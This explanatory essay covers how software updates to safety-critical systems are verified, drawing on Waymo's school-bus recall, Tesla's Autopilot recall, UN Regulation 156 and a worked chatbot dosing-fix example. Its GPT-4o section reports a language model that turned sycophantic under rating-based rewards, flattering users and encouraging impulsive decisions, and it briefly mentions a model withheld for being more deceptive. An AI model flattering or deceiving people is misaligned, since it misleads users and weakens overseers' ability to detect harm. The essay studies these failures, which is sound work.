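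Waymo explained the cause to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the feature sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and made it drive on. This is a case of data coupling, in which an existing feature fails because another part of the program sends it different values. An engineer who had traced the predictions to every feature that uses them might have thought to test this one near a school bus.

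The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first event Waymo later linked to the fault happened on 22 September, so the gradual roll-out gave no warning that the company recognised. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. The cars received it in steps from 5 November to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first event. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault and reported no collisions. It filed the recall in December, after all 3,067 affected cars had received the new software.

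Waymo could have considered rolling back to the release before 20 August, in which the fault had not appeared. That would have needed no new code, but it would have removed every improvement made since August, including any safety fixes.

Waymo described its testing of the correction only as "successful validation". A week before the recall filing, NHTSA had asked for much more in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), including every relevant test with its measurements and criteria, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. A sample-size calculation needs that last number. When NHTSA opened its first investigation, it noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Most of those miles involved no school bus and so gave no evidence about this fault.

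The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the cars in those five violations may not yet have received the correction, but that can't explain a further violation on 1 December, which CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) describes as the 20th citation of the school year. By late January the district had counted 23 incidents, Education Week (2026) reported.

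One of the January incidents shows that a car can still fail even when a correction works. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board, describes a Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. The car then sent a question to a human assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November correction concerned how the car weighs blocking a bus against staying where it is, so it could not protect against a wrong answer from the assistant. A test of the whole function would have to include the remote assistant, just as a test of the shutdown valve has to include the signal cable.

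In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said the whole fleet had the new software, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

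Austin recorded 20 citations in roughly the first 15 weeks of the school year, so going about 20 school weeks without any is unlikely to be luck. This is evidence that the cars improved, provided they met as many school buses as before and cameras and police kept recording violations. But the improvement may have come from changes Waymo made after the recall.

While the evidence was still coming in, Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school. Waymo refused, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Its chief safety officer, quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), said Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, an average over all driving is weak evidence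 about one rare situation. Waymo would have lost some business by staying off the road for a few hours a day, but it would have avoided most encounters with school buses until it had shown that its correction worked.

Waymo has accepted such limits elsewhere. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers a fault that could send its cars into freeway construction zones at speed. Waymo kept the cars off freeways while it worked on the fault, and later returned to them. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that in November 2026 California barred the cars from its freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and that Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. The school-bus inquiry was still open at the time.

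### Tesla's Autopilot recall

The correction to Tesla's Autopilot was harder to verify, because it had to change what drivers do. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA found at least 13 crashes with one or more deaths in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part. In December 2023 Tesla acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and began recall 23V-838, which covered about two million cars. The software update made five changes:

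- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the control instead of two. With this option, a driver who overrides the steering by accident also switches off the cruise control, and the car slows down noticeably. This makes it harder to believe that the car is still steering.
- Away from highways, the system became stricter about the driver's attention when the car approached traffic lights and similar controls.
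- It monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot started.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week.
- On two models, the warnings became larger and moved up the screen.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether this remedy was enough. The agency knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), in 9 of them the car hit something or someone in its path, in 6 it lost its grip on the road, and in 5 the driver had accidentally overridden the steering.

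Twenty crashes among two million cars don't prove that the update failed, because it could have prevented many others. NHTSA has to compare crash rates to judge whether the update worked, so it asked Tesla for the weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. Even this comparison could mislead if owners who install updates promptly are also more careful drivers.

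NHTSA's own tests give more direct evidence. With the cabin camera covered, its engineers could not find a difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. They also found that drivers could switch the one-pull option on or off while driving. In cars that received the update after sale, the option was off until the owner found it in a menu. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but this includes cars whose drivers don't use the option.

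NHTSA gives no test results from Tesla in its opening summary. In its letter, it asked how Tesla had validated the changes with human participants and whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes the changes would prevent. It also asked about later modifications. Tesla had altered the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that follows the start of Autopilot, so crash figures from the first weeks may come from a version that the cars no longer run. Tesla had also released separate updates, outside the recall, to address skidding on wet roads and crashes in turning lanes.

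NHTSA appears not to have closed this inquiry. In April 2026 it did close one into another Tesla feature, which lets owners move a parked car by phone. Tesla had corrected that feature through several updates, and CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the incidents were infrequent and minor, with no known injuries. NHTSA added that closing the case was not a finding that the feature had no defect. Because so little harm was at stake, the regulator could accept weaker evidence than it could for Autopilot.

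### What UN Regulation 156 requires

US carmakers can release updates without prior approval, and NHTSA steps in if it suspects a defect. The European Union, Japan and a number of other countries apply UN Regulation 156, which requires a carmaker to have an approved system for managing updates. An authority inspects the system and issues a certificate that is valid for at most three years. For each update, the carmaker has to:

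- record the software versions and configuration before and after the update,
- identify which other systems depend on the changed one,
- confirm that the update suits the cars that will receive it,
- assess whether it affects an approved system, changes what the car can do, or affects anything the car needs for safe operation,
- record that the update has passed verification and validation, and
- tell users what the update changes.

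If the update affects the basis on which the authority approved the car, the carmaker needs further approval before releasing it.

The regulation also covers rollback, but only when the installation of a wireless update fails or stops halfway. The car must then be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state. Waymo's August release had a different problem, since cars that installed it correctly could still drive past a school bus. The duty to identify dependencies is more relevant to that fault. The regulation does not require carmakers to release updates in stages or specify how much driving would show that an update is safe.

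### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of ChatGPT's memory and newer data. It also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this.

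Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts and involve no users. The results generally looked good, including those for the model's behaviour. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing it with the old version. Those users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk with each new model before launch, said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

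The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's system instructions to reduce the harm. It began rolling back the update on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours to finish because it wanted to avoid causing new problems. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update reached a very large number of people in only a few days.

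A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because OpenAI measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. More users would only have made that measurement more precise. The 900,000 uses in the earlier example are enough only if the company counts the harm directly. The training also rewarded the model for good ratings, so ratings were a poor independent check.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, let volunteers try some updates before launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The first two promises seem the most useful, because the volunteers may like flattery as much as other users do. In 2026 OpenAI decided not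 to release GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor, which is at least consistent with the first promise.

### An urgent fix

Suppose a chatbot receives 400 questions a day from people who have missed a dose of a blood thinner. In one case out of ten, it tells them to double the next dose, which could cause dangerous bleeding. The previous version has the same fault, so rolling back would not fix it. The developers write a new system instruction that tells the model not to suggest a dose and to send people to the medicine's leaflet or a pharmacist. Running all their usual tests would take three days, and the old version would give 40 dangerous answers on each of them.

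The instruction can also do harm, because a model made cautious about doses might refuse to tell a parent what to do about an overdose. The developers therefore divide their tests by what could go wrong and how bad it would be.

| Check | When | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 299 real questions about missed doses, drawn at random | Before release | If all pass, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, compared with 10% before |
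| Questions about overdoses, poisoning and children's doses, on both versions | Before release | The instruction is most likely to cause regressions here, and they could be fatal |
| Tests for the most serious harms, such as suicide and weapons | Before release | A later correction can't undo these harms |
| A check that every product receives the instruction | Before release | Some products may use a separate text |
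| Harmless questions on other subjects | Within three days | An unnecessary refusal usually does little harm |
| Long conversations and less common languages | Within three days | People have to grade many of the answers, which takes time |

The checks before release take two hours. To see whether this is a sensible compromise, suppose there is a 15% chance that the instruction causes a new fault, which would produce 200 bad answers a day until the full tests reveal it after three days. The two-hour checks would find four out of five such faults, leaving a 3% chance. If the instruction does stop the old fault, the expected numbers of bad answers are:

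| Decision | From the old version | From a new fault | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release immediately | 0 | 0.15 × 600 = 90 | 90 |
| Release after two hours of tests | 3 | 0.03 × 600 = 18 | 21 |
| Release after three days of tests | 120 | 0 | 120 |

Only the short tests are worth the delay. Waiting for all the tests would make sense only if the chance of a new fault were still about 20% after the first two hours. The calculation treats all bad answers as equally harmful, which is another reason to test for the worst ones first.

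A staged release would be a poor choice here, because if only 10% of users got the instruction on the first day, the others would receive 36 dangerous answers. Releasing it to 1% of users for a few minutes would still be useful, because that is long enough to show whether the chatbot has stopped answering altogether.

The later tests can count towards verifying the fix if they meet the same conditions as a periodic test in a plant, such as written criteria, a fixed date and a plan for failure. If a test fails, withdrawing the instruction would bring back the dangerous advice, so the developers need another fallback, such as a filter that replaces any answer about missed doses with a pharmacist's phone number. They could also use this filter during the two hours of testing, provided they have checked that it lets emergency advice through.

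The fixed date matters too, because nobody will feel much pressure to finish the tests once the 40 dangerous answers a day have stopped.

### When nothing seems to go wrong

A week without complaints after the fix is only weak evidence that it worked. The shutdown valve's successful closures and failures both leave a record, but a chatbot's failures often leave none. Someone who takes a double dose and falls ill may never connect the illness with the chatbot, and someone it has talked into a bad decision may be grateful for the advice.

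If people report only one harm in ten, the company needs about 9 million uses, instead of 900,000, to notice the doubled rate. An update can also change how often people report harms. If it doubles the number of harms but makes each one half as likely to be reported, because the answers now sound kinder, the number of reports stays the same and further use won't reveal the change. The GPT-4o update carried this risk, since flattery makes people less likely to complain.

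Users also adapt to a system's faults, so a drop in failures may not mean the system has improved. Suppose half of the people who ask about missed doses stop trusting the answers and go elsewhere. Dangerous answers fall from 40 to 20 a day, although the model is as bad as before. The company can see that the failure rate hasn't changed by dividing failures by the number of questions on that subject, but it also has to ask why fewer people are asking.

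A first month without incidents is weak evidence that a system will be safe in its tenth, because people may change how they use it. The longer a driver-assistance system works without trouble, the less closely a driver may watch the road, so the same software can become riskier as its record improves. People who want to misuse a chatbot learn which wordings get past its filter and share them.

The best protection is to look for harm without relying on users to report it. In Austin, school bus cameras recorded violations by Waymo cars, some of which had nobody inside. A chatbot company can grade a random sample of conversations, if its privacy rules allow it. But even sampling is slow to detect very rare harms. At 10,000 conversations a day, grading 900,000 would take 90 days. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would also produce about 100 false alarms a day, while a real harm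 would appear only once every five to ten days.
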